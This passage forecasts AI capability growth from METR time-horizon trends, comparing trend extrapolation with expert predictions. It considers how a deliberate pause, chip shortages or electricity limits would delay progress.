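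Extending the trend has also been more accurate than some plausible arguments for departing from it. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen good reasons to expect a sudden jump in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that tenfold annual growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets, but the horizon was still growing tenfold a year in November.

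Over the same one to two years, most experts and forecasters in surveys and contests expected too little progress, and extending simple trends would have corrected many of their errors. There is no such evidence for forecasts ten years ahead. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, so nobody has yet been able to test a forecast based on them over even two years. Older examples are mixed. Hans Moravec's projection of computing power was about right after more than two decades, but the growth rates expected in 1982 for American robots led to a forecast of twice the actual number after eight years.

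### Slowdowns and shortages

A deliberate slowdown would break the trend without showing that the original measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if companies go as fast as they can, but urge them to pause. If all research stopped for a year, the forecast date would be at least a year later.

The effects of a partial limit are harder to forecast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that companies under such a limit would have a reason to use more reinforcement learning and could keep improving their training methods while they waited. Progress might slow and then jump when the limit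 was lifted, much as gw thinks happened by accident at OpenAI.

A shortage of chips would have a more gradual effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would sustain about 54% of the previous rate of progress. If growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.7, and the wait for a time horizon of one working year would rise from 22 months to about 41. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need chips to develop better algorithms.

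Electricity could impose a similar limit. Suppose a company trains a model at a site that draws 1 gigawatt, about as much as the largest campuses AI companies planned to finish in 2026. If training compute grows fourfold each year and chips become a third more energy-efficient, the power needed triples annually. After three years the site would need 27 gigawatts, more than 5% of average electricity use in the United States, and after five years it would need about half of that average.
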